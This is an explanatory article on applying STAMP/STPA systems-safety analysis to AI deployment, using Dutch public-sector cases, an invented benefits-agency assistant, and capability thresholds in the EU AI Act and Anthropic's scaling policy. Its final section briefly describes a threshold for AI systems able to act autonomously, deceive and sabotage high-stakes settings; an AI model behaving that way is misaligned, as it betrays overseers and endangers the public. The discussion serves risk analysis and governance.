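# Systems-theoretic hazard analysis (STAMP and STPA) for general-purpose AI deployment

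## What STAMP and STPA are, and why they treat safety as control

STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) is a model of how accidents happen. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method, based on that model, for working out how a system could cause harm before it does. Both come from safety engineering and treat safety as a matter of control. A chemical plant, a ferry or a government office stays safe as long as the people, organisations and machines in charge of it keep its behaviour within certain limits. Losses occur when they fail to do so. A loss here means any outcome that the system's stakeholders will not accept, including death, injury, financial damage, a failed mission or a leak of private information.

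Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed STAMP. *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (Leveson, 2004) proposed the hypothesis that systems theory is a useful way to analyse accidents, especially those that arise from interactions between components. Systems theory dates from the 1930s and 1940s, when engineers and biologists began to study wholes whose behaviour they could not work out by examining each part separately. Leveson also drew much from the safety researchers Jens Rasmussen and Inge Svedung, who had modelled risk management as a hierarchy of levels running from government down to the hazardous work itself. Their model still described events as chains of cause and effect. Leveson extended the idea of control to the machinery and its design. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) sets out the model at book length.

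### Safety and reliability

Engineers have long tried to make systems safe by making their parts reliable, and older hazard analysis techniques, such as fault trees, mostly look for parts that might fail. Leveson starts from the claim that safety and reliability are different properties. She defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, where an accident is an unplanned and unacceptable loss. A part can meet its specification and still contribute to a loss if the specification is wrong for circumstances nobody foresaw.

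An accident at a batch chemical reactor in England shows how a system can be unsafe even when every component works. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of water into a condenser that cooled the reaction. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave every setting as it was and sound an alarm. One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, so it sounded the alarm and froze the settings. By coincidence, it had just let catalyst into the reactor and had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the water stayed at a low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the atmosphere. Leveson points out that no component had failed, and that more reliable components would not have prevented the release.

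The programmers' orders to freeze the settings after a fault were sensible for most moments in the plant's operation. Freezing them became dangerous only when catalyst was already in the reactor and the water had not yet caught up, so the danger depended on both flows together. Testing the computer against its own requirements would have found nothing wrong. The designers needed a safety constraint, meaning a condition that the system must satisfy to prevent a dangerous state, on the relation between catalyst and water. Leveson suggests that a physical interlock could have kept the catalyst valve shut while the water valve was closed. In this accident some water was already running, so the interlock would also have had to check the flow rate.

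Systems theorists call properties like safety emergent because they belong to the whole system and have no meaning at the level of its parts. The shape of an apple, for example, has no meaning at the level of its cells. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a bench, but the "safety of the valve" has no meaning until one knows which plant the valve is in. Leveson also gives the example of a gun, which is equally reliable in an empty desert and in a crowded shopping mall, but not equally safe.

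Unreliable behavior can also be safe. Plant operators who depart from written procedure are technically unreliable, but sometimes their departure prevents an accident. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, the accident happened partly because operators followed the instructions from their training.

### The control loop and its four conditions

Safety constraints need something to enforce them, so the basic unit of STAMP is a control loop. A controller (a person, an organisation or a program) issues control actions to a controlled process and receives feedback about what the process is doing. The controller uses this feedback to update its process model, which *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2018) describes as the controller's beliefs about the process. *STPA intro* distinguishes this model from the control algorithm, the procedure the controller uses to choose an action based on those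 beliefs. A thermostat's process model holds little more than the current and target temperatures. When the current temperature is below the target, the thermostat switches the heating on. Sensor readings update the stored temperature as the room warms, and the thermostat switches the heating off when the temperature reaches the target.

A process model contains the current state of the process, the ways that state can change, and the relations that should hold among its variables. An air traffic controller keeps a very large one in her head. An oil refinery manager's model covers things such as safety equipment maintenance and how well the staff are trained, and the head of the company has a coarser model that covers every refinery. Each of them is a controller and also part of the process that someone higher up controls.

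Leveson takes four conditions for control from control theory. The controller must have a goal, which in STAMP includes the safety constraints it has to enforce. It must also be able to affect the state of the process and to observe that state, and it must have, or be, a model of the process. The capsizing of the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* near Zeebrugge shows how a controller can satisfy some of these conditions and still lose control. The captain knew that the ship must not sail with its car-deck doors open, and he had the authority to wait, but he believed the doors were shut. The first officer, who normally stayed on deck to make sure, had gone back to the wheelhouse early to keep the ship on schedule.

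Even with all four, control can fail if they come too late. A sensor may report only at intervals, and a process may respond slowly to a command, so a controller often has to act on an estimate of the process's current state. A correct control action may also have no effect because its recipient does not carry it out.

Leveson holds that a mismatch between the process model and the process can usually explain accidents in which no part has failed. Her standard example is Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999 during its descent. Sensors on the landing legs gave a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, which the flight software registered as a touchdown, so it shut off the descent engines. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, write that the spacecraft was still 40 metres up and that engineers had expected the false signal, but nobody had written it into the software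 requirements.

The evidence for this account is weaker than retellings suggest. NASA received no telemetry from the descent, and in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team*, Young told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the false touchdown signal was the most probable of several possible causes, based on tests done afterwards. The software also may not have met its specification. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, the software was required to ignore such signals, but the requirement did not describe them, and the designers failed to allow for them. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2001) records that neither the software specification nor the test plans called for a check that the system was immune to transient signals. In both accounts, the error arose in translating the spacecraft's design into software requirements,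 and a search for broken parts would not have found it. The reactor is a clearer example of components that met their specifications.

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022), a chapter that applies Leveson's lessons to AI, uses "process model" for all four conditions together. Leveson's narrower use is more helpful in an analysis because it separates problems that need different fixes. A controller that holds a false belief needs better information, while one that lacks the power to act needs authority or a working connection.

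"Control" has a wide meaning in STAMP. It covers physical design, such as barriers and interlocks, as well as maintenance routines, company procedures, regulation, insurance, the courts and self-interest. Leveson calls a control passive if it works merely by being present. For example, if the circuit for a high-power outlet runs through the door that covers it, opening the door cuts the power without anyone having to notice a danger. An active control has to detect a dangerous condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before the loss occurs, and any of those stages can fail. Software has let engineers replace many passive controls with active ones, and it has also removed the physical limits that used to keep designs simple enough to understand.

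Leveson and Thomas claim that STAMP includes all the causes found in older accident models and adds others. STAMP is so broad that an investigator can redescribe almost any accident as the lack of some constraint, so a successful redescription is weak evidence for the model. It would be stronger evidence if analysts using STAMP found hazards that other methods miss.

### STPA and CAST

STAMP is a set of assumptions about how accidents occur, while STPA gives analysts a procedure to follow. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) describes that procedure in four steps.

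1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the boundary between the system and its environment, and the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under some worst-case conditions in that environment.
2. Model the control structure, a map of the controllers, their control actions and the feedback that reaches them.
3. Identify the unsafe control actions, those that would lead to a hazard in a given context because a controller gives them, fails to give them, times them badly or applies them for the wrong duration.
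4. Identify the loss scenarios, which are accounts of why an unsafe control action would occur, or why a correct one would not be carried out.

Analysts take the steps in this order but return to earlier ones as they learn more. They can begin while the system is still a sketch, which Leveson and Thomas count as a main advantage because a safety requirement costs much less to meet before the design is fixed than after.

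CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the same model to an accident that has already happened, so the investigator knows which loss occurred and has a record of events to explain. An analyst using STPA has no such loss or record and must reason forward from what the controllers could do.

### General-purpose AI and an invented example

Such an analysis has to meet different demands for embedded machine learning and general-purpose AI. An embedded model is trained for one task and built into one organisation's process. Typically, it might score benefit claims for signs of fraud. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task and ends up in products its developer did not design. The analysis then has to consider the developer that trains the model, the integrator that builds a product on it, and the operator that puts the product to use. One company can fill more than one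 of these roles. Safety engineers often use "operator" for the person at the controls, such as a pilot or a plant worker, but in the AI supply chain the operator is an organisation.

Dobbe argues that technical choices about a model or algorithm cannot by themselves make an AI system safe because, as Leveson says of valves, the danger depends on where a component is used and what it connects to. A general-purpose model can be deployed in many settings, and STPA's steps are easier to follow in just one, so the example that follows uses a single invented deployment.

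A benefits agency gives its caseworkers an AI assistant. A developer trained the general-purpose model behind it without designing it for benefits work. An integrator connected the model to the agency's case files and payment system, wrote the model's standing instructions and sold the product to the agency, which is the operator. The assistant reads case files and drafts decision letters, which a caseworker checks and sends. It can also place a hold on a payment. A hold takes effect at once and lasts until a caseworker lifts it.

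The assistant is a controller when it places a hold on a payment, but not when it drafts a letter, because a person decides what to do with the draft. The payment is the controlled process, the hold is the control action, and the case file provides the feedback. The caseworker in turn controls the assistant by lifting its holds and correcting its drafts.

Suppose the standing instructions call for a hold whenever a required document is missing, and the agency's mailroom has five working days to scan incoming post. A claimant sends her tenancy agreement on time. On the third day the assistant checks her file, finds no agreement and places a hold, so her rent money does not arrive. The mailroom is within its target, the assistant has followed its instructions, and the payment system has done what the hold required. As at the reactor, each part has met its specification, and the loss comes from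 how the parts interact. In terms of the four conditions, the assistant has a goal and the power to act, but it can observe only what the agency has scanned, and its process model equates a paper missing from the file with a paper never sent.

An engineer who suspects that a thermostat's process model is wrong can look up the stored temperature, but nobody can look up the assistant's process model that way, because only part of it is text in the case file. The rest depends on how a very large model, trained elsewhere on other material, turns that text into a conclusion. The four conditions also depend on different organizations. The agency knows the benefit rules and what a wrongful hold does to a claimant. The integrator decided which files the assistant reads and which actions it can take. The developer shaped the model that connects those files to those actions, and may never have heard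 of the agency.

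## What the method showed about machine learning in public agencies

Much of the work that applies STAMP's ideas to machine learning in government comes from one group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, and it mostly concerns embedded models. Dobbe co-wrote the main studies that followed his 2022 chapter, so agreement among these works is weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had reached the same results.

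### Seven lessons from system safety

Dobbe took seven lessons that Leveson had drawn from accidents with automated systems and argued that each applies to AI.

1. High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety.
2. An accident involves a whole system of people, organisations and technology, and a chain of events leading back to a root cause cannot describe it adequately.
3. Probabilities may not be the best way to understand risk or to communicate it.
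4. Operators make errors because of the environment they work in, so preventing errors means changing that environment.
5. Software that runs reliably can still be unsafe, because the most serious faults lie in its requirements.
6. Systems tend to drift towards higher risk, in ways that designers can predict and managers can watch for.
7. Blame gets in the way of learning how the system as a whole produced a loss.

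Predictive policing illustrates the lesson about reliability. A police force trains a model on its own records to predict crime, and engineers measure and correct the bias in the model's outputs. But officers still use their discretion on the street, and if they make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, the force trains its next model on those arrests. The bias then returns through the data, even though the earlier model passed its tests. Dobbe proposes defining the system broadly enough to include the police practices that produce the data and those that use the predictions.

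The lesson about probability concerns training, which adjusts a model so that its outputs match the desired ones as often as possible. Dobbe objects that this combines many different dangerous situations into a single score, without anyone naming the situations or deciding how to guard against them. His example is the Dutch childcare benefits affair, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many families fell into debt and had to sell their homes or cars. The tax authority had used a risk classification system to help find suspects, and dual nationality counted as a risk factor, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

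Dobbe checks that system against the four conditions for control. It could affect families, because its output informed decisions about them, but it observed them through illegitimate inputs. It contained no model of how a false accusation affects a household, and nobody had given it a safety constraint against false accusations. Knowing the system's error rate would not have filled either gap. Dobbe argues that if the designers had modelled how a wrong classification affects a family's finances and health, they could have written a constraint against unjustified accusations and backed it with a proper way to contest them.

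Dobbe wrote this while investigations were still under way, and he chose the case knowing how it had ended. The exercise shows that the four conditions can describe the affair in an orderly way, but not that an analyst would have predicted the harm. Dobbe calls it naive to think that system safety methods transfer straightforwardly to AI, because AI is so flexible that process models and control structures become hard to write. He also warns that any formal model of a system can entrench existing power relations, and he wants the people most at risk to be included in the process.

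### Interviews with Dutch professionals

*Integral system safety for machine learning in the public sector* (Delfos, Zuiderwijk and colleagues, 2024) draws on 11 interviews with 12 professionals at ten Dutch public organisations. Half were data scientists or managers at agencies that use machine learning, and the other half worked for bodies that supervise its use. None was an expert in system safety. The researchers asked broadly about "the risks" of machine learning in the public sector and ways to reduce them.

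The researchers then coded the transcripts, labelling passages to compare them. They took their initial codes from Leveson's concepts and arranged them in five groups: institutional factors, technical factors, mitigation strategies, conditions for control, and accidents. A first reading added 18 codes, for a total of 41, attached to 128 quotations. After a second coder read the material, there were 51 codes, and recoding every transcript with this larger set produced 328 quotations. The article does not report how often the two coders agreed. The researchers grouped the codes into themes, which produced five categories of risk factor: organisational complexity, an underdeveloped safety culture, a lack of knowledge, poor data and algorithm quality, and system complexity.

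Organisational complexity covers problems that arise when several bodies share a process. In one interview, two supervisors described a citizen who kept suffering from wrong decisions. When everyone involved finally met, they discovered that the organisation receiving the data interpreted it differently from the one that issued it. Another interviewee worried that when duties overlap, people tend to assume things will be all right because they know somebody else is also responsible.

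All the interviewees said that an organisation's culture affects safety. Several distrusted checklists, and one said that they make people "stop thinking". Others described a fear of publicity. At one organisation, the political reaction to a mistake was so strong that it still hampered the open development of algorithms four years later. In TU Delft's *A safe and just algorithm start with a systems perspective*, Dobbe similarly blames a culture of fear for the tax authority's inability to put the injured families first.

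Under lack of knowledge, interviewees said that agencies expect caseworkers to check a model's output but often do not train them to do so. They also mentioned managers who push for machine learning because it is fashionable, and consultants who take their knowledge with them when they leave. They disagreed about data and algorithm quality. Most saw a risk in biased data or weak predictions, and one knew of an algorithm in use despite very low accuracy, but another doubted that things often go wrong in the technical details. The remaining category, system complexity, included models that take input from other models, so one bad result leads to more.

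Delfos and colleagues compared these answers with Leveson's theory and found four themes that the theory treats as essential but the interviewees missed or underplayed.

- **Explicit safety goals and constraints.** An agency has to say which accidents its system must prevent before it can write a constraint, such as the rule that a passenger train cannot move with a door open.
- **Systemic factors in design.** Interviewees knew that biased data was a hazard but wanted to solve the problem inside the model. In TU Delft's *How system safety can make Machine Learning systems safer* (2024), Delfos also takes police records as his example and places the fault in the recording.
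- **Safety control structures.** Interviewees wanted clear responsibilities, but the researchers found little attention to which constraints each level of authority imposes on the one below. Parliament had made the Dutch Data Protection Authority its "algorithm watchdog" without extending its legal mandate.
- **Drift towards higher risk.** Safeguards weaken under pressure to save money, especially when no accident has happened for a while.

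The researchers conclude that policymakers should give these themes more attention. This assumes that the interviewees' silence reflects a gap in practice, but it could have other explanations. A data scientist can give a fairly full answer about risks without describing the chain of authority above her. Agencies may pursue safety goals under other names, such as legal requirements or objection procedures. The theory developed around aircraft and chemical plants, and its themes may matter less in a benefits office. Interviews with broad questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

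Delfos and colleagues planned to reject their hypothesis, that systems theory describes machine learning systems best, if they found observations that contradicted the theory or failed to support it. Parts of the theory that nobody mentioned would not count against it. This test was easy to pass, because the codes came from the theory and almost any risk an interviewee could name would fit under institutional or technical factors. The interviewees' belief that bias is a technical problem arguably contradicted the theory, since it is the component-level view that Leveson rejects, but the researchers recorded it as a shortcoming of current practice and kept their hypothesis.

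Some of the gaps are also smaller than they look. One interviewee explained why staff find it hard to stay critical: "It has been working for years, so why should I criticize?" This closely resembles the complacency that, according to the theory, underlies drift.

The study shows that people at several levels of Dutch government, when asked a general question about risk, raised organisational causes as well as technical ones. It collected perceptions, so it does not measure how often any of these causes leads to harm. Twelve people are also too few to represent the Dutch public sector, although the researchers argue that their sample does. The researchers did not carry out an STPA. They acknowledge that their reasoning cannot show that systems theory is the best or only lens, and they recommend testing Leveson's methods on individual systems. It would also be useful to give the same transcripts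 to analysts who start from a different theory and see whether that theory fits equally well.

### What organisations leave out when they manage a model

Some risks appear only once people start to use a model, and the routines for managing models may miss them. In *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, Dobbe and Wolters (2024) studied such routines in the financial industry, concentrating on MLOps, a set of practices for automating the building, testing, release and monitoring of machine learning models. They asked people who design and manage models, at financial organisations and at a company that supplies them, to draw the steps of their work.

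The combined drawings showed a three-stage cycle in which staff build a model by experiment, deploy it in the organisation's processes, and monitor it in operation, returning to the design if certain performance indicators warrant it. The cycle covers data, software and technical measures but leaves out the people who act on the predictions, the reasoning behind their decisions, and what happens to those affected. Staff could therefore misread the output of a model that does well on every indicator, and no step in the cycle would lead anyone to check.

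Dobbe and Wolters searched the literature for vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses through which hazards can emerge in the setting where a system is used, and sorted them into eight dimensions. To validate the dimensions, they interviewed people around two real applications, including outsiders involved in auditing or advocacy. The interviews also revealed seven challenges in dealing with the vulnerabilities. All the organisations in the mapping relied on the same outside company for their MLOps, so the cycle may partly reflect that company's practices. The researchers finished the work in early 2022, before the rapid spread of generative AI. They think their findings largely apply to newer systems, but they have not tested this or validated their proposed guidelines.

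### The childcare benefits affair and Dutch social security

Auditors and parliament documented the childcare benefits affair in detail, which allows a closer look at the method. CAST is the natural choice for a loss that has already occurred, but there appears to be no published CAST study of the affair. In *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe applied STPA to the tax authority's core processes as they were during the affair and found three mechanisms behind the hazards.

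One problem was a lack of coordination. Several divisions could enter and update fraud signals in a central database, and each followed its own standards. Caseworkers had trouble finding out who had registered, changed or acted on a signal, and the quality of the data declined.

A monitoring list of people suspected of fraud or gross negligence also created a feedback loop. Once a person was on the list, risk models flagged any new signal about them and sent it to a caseworker for a personal check. Until 2019, the authority also used the list to train and test those models. Being on the list therefore made a finding of fraud more likely, whether or not the finding was correct. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

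In the remaining mechanism, different offices understood the same checkbox differently. The box, labelled "1x1", indicated that a case needed further assessment, and it was ticked by default for people who had unknowingly submitted a faulty tax return. Staff at the national debt collection centre took it to mean verified fraud, so they treated these people as having no right to a personal payment plan.

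These findings fit STAMP's claim that losses can arise from the way parts interact. A more accurate risk model would not have helped the debt collectors understand what the checkbox meant. But Enbergs and colleagues took the facts about the checkbox and the length of time on the list from a 2021 report by the accounting firm PwC, so they used STPA to organise evidence that others had already uncovered. A parliamentary inquiry also looked well beyond the algorithms, and according to DutchNews it found that the government had acted illegally and that MPs and the press had created a hype. The affair would be much stronger evidence for STPA if an analyst had used the method to predict the harm before the authority introduced its fraud-signal system.

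*Controlling the Point of Emergence* (Enbergs, 2024), a master's thesis on the same affair, derives six main safety constraints from the hazards, each with several sub-constraints. It also proposes indicators to warn an agency when an assumption behind a constraint no longer holds. These proposals were evaluated only in a workshop, and Enbergs calls for empirical studies of whether they work.

*Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*, by Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe, tries STPA on a much wider system. It covers the Dutch agencies that pay unemployment benefits, pensions and other social insurance, their supervisors, the ministries and the network the agencies use to exchange data. Because the system has so many parties, the study begins with an actor analysis, a method from policy studies that maps what each party wants, believes and has the power to do.

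The broad scope of the analysis by Segeren and colleagues caused difficulties. Their six losses include a citizen unjustly using benefits and a citizen suffering an unjust or disproportionate investigation, and stricter checks may well reduce the first while increasing the second. Their hazards are very general: flawed logic in algorithmic systems, flawed information in those systems, and citizens' flawed understanding of the role that algorithms play. The three loss scenarios at the end of the analysis have almost the same titles as the hazards, although each adds contributing factors, such as narrow performance targets or agencies that define the same data differently. Segeren and colleagues left out specific safety constraints, which they report "proved difficult" to formulate because of both the type of system and the broad scope.

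### Why these cases suited the method

Embedded models in public agencies were easier to analyse because one organisation was accountable for the process, an analyst could identify the controllers, and the model had a known output and one main purpose. The studies only partly support each of these four points.

In the childcare benefits affair, the tax authority ran the benefits process and was the accountable organisation. The finance minister answered for it politically, and the cabinet eventually resigned over the affair. But Enbergs records that the contractor Capgemini developed the fraud-signal system, and that police, prosecutors and municipalities could receive information from it. Neither the authority nor its contractors had a clear incentive to avoid harming the wrong people. The professionals Delfos and colleagues interviewed also said that private suppliers make it harder to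 know who is accountable and can misunderstand how an agency intends to use a system.

Responsibility was therefore shared even in these cases. The tax authority still had power over its own process, so an analyst could address a constraint to someone able to carry it out. This may help explain why Enbergs arrived at constraints for one authority while Segeren and colleagues found them difficult to write for a whole sector. Two studies are not enough to confirm this explanation, particularly since Enbergs also had a thoroughly investigated scandal to work from.

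Controllers were easier to identify afterwards than at the time. An analyst with the audit reports can trace a fraud signal through the divisions that handled it, but the caseworkers could not. Some supposed controllers had little control. Interviewees told Delfos and colleagues that citizens should act as a check on government algorithms, but the researchers argue that citizens cannot see the risks, do not understand the systems and have few means of intervening. The new Dutch algorithm supervisor had no formal powers of its own when Segeren and colleagues studied it.

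The output was a flag or a score, so an analyst can follow it from one desk to the next and ask at each what happens if it is wrong. The "1x1" box shows that staff can misunderstand even a single tick. But the ways to misread a checkbox are limited, and an analyst can list most of them in advance, which is much harder to do for a model that writes free text.

The risk models were meant to find likely fraud, but the agencies that use such models have several aims. Segeren and colleagues found agencies torn between serving citizens and enforcing rules, and between efficiency and attention to personal circumstances. An analyst could still start from the model's one task and work out how a mistake in it would affect a family. A large language model has no single task to start from. In 2022, Dobbe was already calling these models unsafe by design, arguing that they are complex and flexible and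 that developers struggle to impose reasonable safety requirements on them.

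## Losses, hazards and safety constraints for a system with no fixed use

STPA's first step starts from outcomes, so an analyst can begin it without knowing how the model works. Leveson and Thomas divide the step into three main parts: naming the losses, identifying the system states that could lead to them (the hazards), and turning each hazard into a constraint. All three are manageable for a single deployment, such as the benefits agency's assistant. A developer whose model goes into many products can also name losses, but soon struggles to identify the hazards.

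### Naming the losses

Leveson and Thomas begin with the system's stakeholders. The analyst lists them, asks what each values, and rewrites each value as a loss. An airline values carrying passengers, for example, so its list includes loss of transportation as well as loss of life. A loss may depend on things the designers do not fully control, but it should not name a component or a cause, such as "brake failure" or "human error". If the stakeholders decide to leave a loss out, the analyst records that decision too.

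At the benefits agency, claimants need the income they are entitled to, people described in the case files want their details kept private, and taxpayers want their money to go where the law intends. The analysis therefore lists three losses, one for each of these interests.

- **L-1:** an entitled person goes without income.
- **L-2:** personal data reach someone with no right to them.
- **L-3:** public money goes to people not entitled to it.

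None of the three mentions the assistant. The same list would have suited the agency when its clerks worked on paper.

### From losses to hazards

Leveson and Thomas set three criteria for a hazard. It must be a state of the whole system, so a broken part or the weather does not qualify. It must lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, though not necessarily every time. And the people in charge must want to prevent it. In their example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material. Engineers can control the release, but they cannot control the wind and may not control where the nearest city is. "Aircraft in flight" fails the third criterion because designers would not want to prevent an aircraft from flying, even though flight can end in a crash.

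Suppose an analyst at the agency writes a hazard as "The assistant misreads a case file and takes an unsafe action." This is badly formed because it names one component, includes a cause, and uses the word "unsafe" without specifying what the agency is trying to avoid. To fix it, the analyst removes the assistant and the misreading and identifies the state of the benefits process that would harm the claimant. The corrected hazard is that a payment is on hold while the claimant qualifies for it.

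In the tenancy agreement case, the assistant read the file correctly, so an analyst searching for misreadings would have overlooked the case. The revised hazard definition covers it, and also covers a justified hold that a caseworker forgets to lift after the claimant has sent her papers.

Each constraint then follows by inverting its hazard.

| Hazard | Worst-case condition | Loss | Safety constraint |
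|---|---|---|---|
| **H-1:** a payment is on hold while the claimant qualifies | Rent is due and the claimant has no savings | L-1 | **SC-1:** a payment must not be on hold while the claimant qualifies |
| **H-2:** case data are exposed to people without authority | One of those people reads the file | L-2 | **SC-2:** people without authority must not have access to case data |
| **H-3:** a payment runs while the claimant does not qualify | The claimant's circumstances change just before payday | L-3 | **SC-3:** a payment must not run while the claimant does not qualify |

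Leveson and Thomas also use a second form of constraint, for what must happen if prevention fails. For H-1, the constraint would be that if a payment is on hold while the claimant qualifies, the agency must find out and release the money before she misses her rent. Neither form should prescribe a solution. "A caseworker must approve every hold" is one way to satisfy SC-1, but the agency could instead take away the assistant's power to place holds. An analyst who writes the first solution into the constraint may never consider the second.

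A real agency would need a longer list. For example, a decision letter that misstates what a claimant is owed could lead her to give up a valid claim even if her payment is never put on hold. Leveson and Thomas suggest keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and revisiting it as later steps turn up new ones.

### Two constraints that conflict

The agency can satisfy both SC-1 and SC-3 if it knows whether a claimant qualifies. Otherwise, it must risk violating one of them, because a payment is either running or on hold. Inversion does not reveal this conflict because it deals with one hazard at a time.

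Some simple arithmetic shows what the choice involves. Let *p* be the probability that the claimant qualifies, given what is in her file. Let *A* be the harm from a wrongful hold and *B* the harm from a wrongful payment. Placing a hold has an expected harm of *pA*, and letting the payment run has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*B*. The hold does less harm only if

*p* < *B* / (*A* + *B*).

If the agency thinks a wrongful hold is four times as bad as a wrongful payment, the right-hand side is 1/5, and it should hold a payment only when the claimant has less than a 20% chance of qualifying. If it thinks the two are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. On the third day after the claimant posted her agreement, the mailroom still had two working days to scan it, so its absence from the file was only weak evidence that she did not qualify. An instruction to hold whenever a document is missing makes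 sense only if *A* is small compared with *B*, or if claimants with missing documents almost never qualify. The integrator may have written the instruction without considering either condition.

This calculation is not part of STPA. Leveson and Thomas let stakeholders rank their losses, but a ranking alone is not enough, because if L-1 always came before L-3, the agency could never hold a payment while any doubt remained. But the calculation combines different harms into one number, a weakness Dobbe identified in the training of models. After a missed payment, one family may lose its home while another only has to make a trip to the bank.

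The agency could also reduce the conflict by continuing to pay until the mailroom's five days are up, then recovering the money if the document never arrives. Some wrongful payments would still go out, but the agency could lose at most a few days' benefit on each. Segeren and colleagues faced a similar conflict across Dutch social security, where no single agency could adopt such a compromise for everyone.

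### What a developer can write without knowing the use

The agency could write H-1 because it knows what its payments, holds and claimants are, but the developer does not know these details when it trains the model. The developer can still name losses, since people in most settings want to avoid death, poverty and leaked data. But a hazard is a state of a particular system, and the developer does not know which systems its model will become part of. A hazard meant to fit every use would be something like "a person relies on a wrong output". "Wrong" has the same fault as "unsafe" had earlier. A summary that leaves out a date may be good enough for a newsletter but disastrous for a claim with a deadline.

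H-2 carries over better than the other two. A developer can expect many products to handle private data and can train its model to be careful with that data, but the developer cannot know who has authority over a given file. For example, only the agency's rules determine that a caseworker may read a claimant's medical report and that her landlord may not.

Established risk management has the same difficulty. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compared risk management standards with practice for the most advanced general-purpose models. Under those standards, an organisation should state a system's intended use at the outset. For general-purpose models, it must also consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, but methods for anticipating misuse are immature, partly because a model's abilities depend on its instructions, its tools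 and the systems around it. Ziosi and colleagues report that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

### Limits on capability and constraints on each deployment

A developer can write constraints based on what its model can do, whatever anyone uses it for, or each organisation that deploys the model can write constraints for its own deployment, as the agency did. The European Union's AI Act contains both approaches. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, explain that the Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its intended uses and predictable misuses, in areas such as employment and essential services. It classes a general-purpose model as carrying systemic risk if the model has "high impact capabilities", and presumes that it does if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). This threshold is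 easy to test, but the amount of computation used in training is only loosely related to any harm.

Capability constraints suit dangers that are much the same wherever the model is used. If a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the danger exists in every product that gives the novice access to that ability, and it also exists if someone steals the model. A benefits agency using the model can neither discover this danger nor prevent it.

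Capability constraints do not prevent harms like L-1. The assistant stopped the claimant's rent money because it noticed that a document was missing, a task that requires no dangerous ability and that a much weaker program could have done. Ziosi and colleagues argue that capability thresholds are a proxy for risk and often leave out the circumstances that turn an ability into a harm. They consider such thresholds poorly suited to risks that a model's performance does not reveal, including risks to fundamental rights.

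They contrast these thresholds with limits in older industries. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. UK nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable. Each limit combines a harm with a maximum tolerable frequency. However, copying this format would not be enough for AI. Leveson and Thomas argue that failure probabilities make sense only for parts that fail at random, and that software and people do not.

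Constraints written for each deployment specify the harm precisely, but somebody has to write them every time, often in an organisation that knows little about the model. They also depend on the deployment having settled uses. If caseworkers start asking the assistant to judge whether a medical report is genuine, the list of hazards is out of date, even though nobody has changed the software. The agency can limit this problem by restricting which files the assistant reads and which actions it can take, which makes a general-purpose model behave a little more like an embedded one.

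### Testing a developer's thresholds

The leading developers publish safety frameworks built around capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example. Version 3.4, the fifth version that year, took effect on July 8, 2026, and has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical or biological weapons, one AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and one the automation of research, for now mainly research on AI.

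STPA treats a hazard as a state of the system, not a capability. Developers want a model to know chemistry, just as aircraft designers want an aircraft to fly. The hazard is a state in which, for example, people with basic technical training can get substantial help from the model in making a weapon. Anthropic recommends that all developers provide a strong argument, which engineers call a safety case, that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. This recommendation is close to the inverse of the hazard. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but does not guarantee it.

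Some of the provisions are testable. For the lower weapons threshold, Anthropic promises filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. A tester could check this by trying the same attacks on both. The threshold itself is harder to apply. Researchers could compare how novices perform on a harmless stand-in task with and without the model. But Anthropic's threshold is "significantly help", and it gives no number, so two testers could agree on the results and still disagree about whether the model had met the threshold.

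A model meets the higher weapons threshold if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon. Anthropic adds that these specialists might number in the hundreds worldwide and that the team might have millions of dollars. No one could responsibly test this in full, so deciding whether a model meets the threshold has to rest on partial tests and expert opinion.

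The sabotage threshold is too vague for an outsider to enforce. It applies to systems that people rely on "highly", that have "extensive" access and a "moderate" capacity to act on their own and to deceive, and that could "plausibly" raise the odds of a global catastrophe, but none of these terms has a measure. Anthropic expects that the threshold may one day apply to AI inside governments, but even then it would concern sabotage on a vast scale, far beyond stopping one family's rent money.

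The research threshold has the clearest numbers. A developer can meet it with a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or with a doubling in the rate of AI progress to which automated research plausibly contributed a lot. Because progress compounds, doubling the rate more than doubles the gain in a year. In Anthropic's illustration, a normal year brings three times the computing power and three times the efficiency, for a ninefold gain. Two years of progress in one would bring an 81-fold gain.

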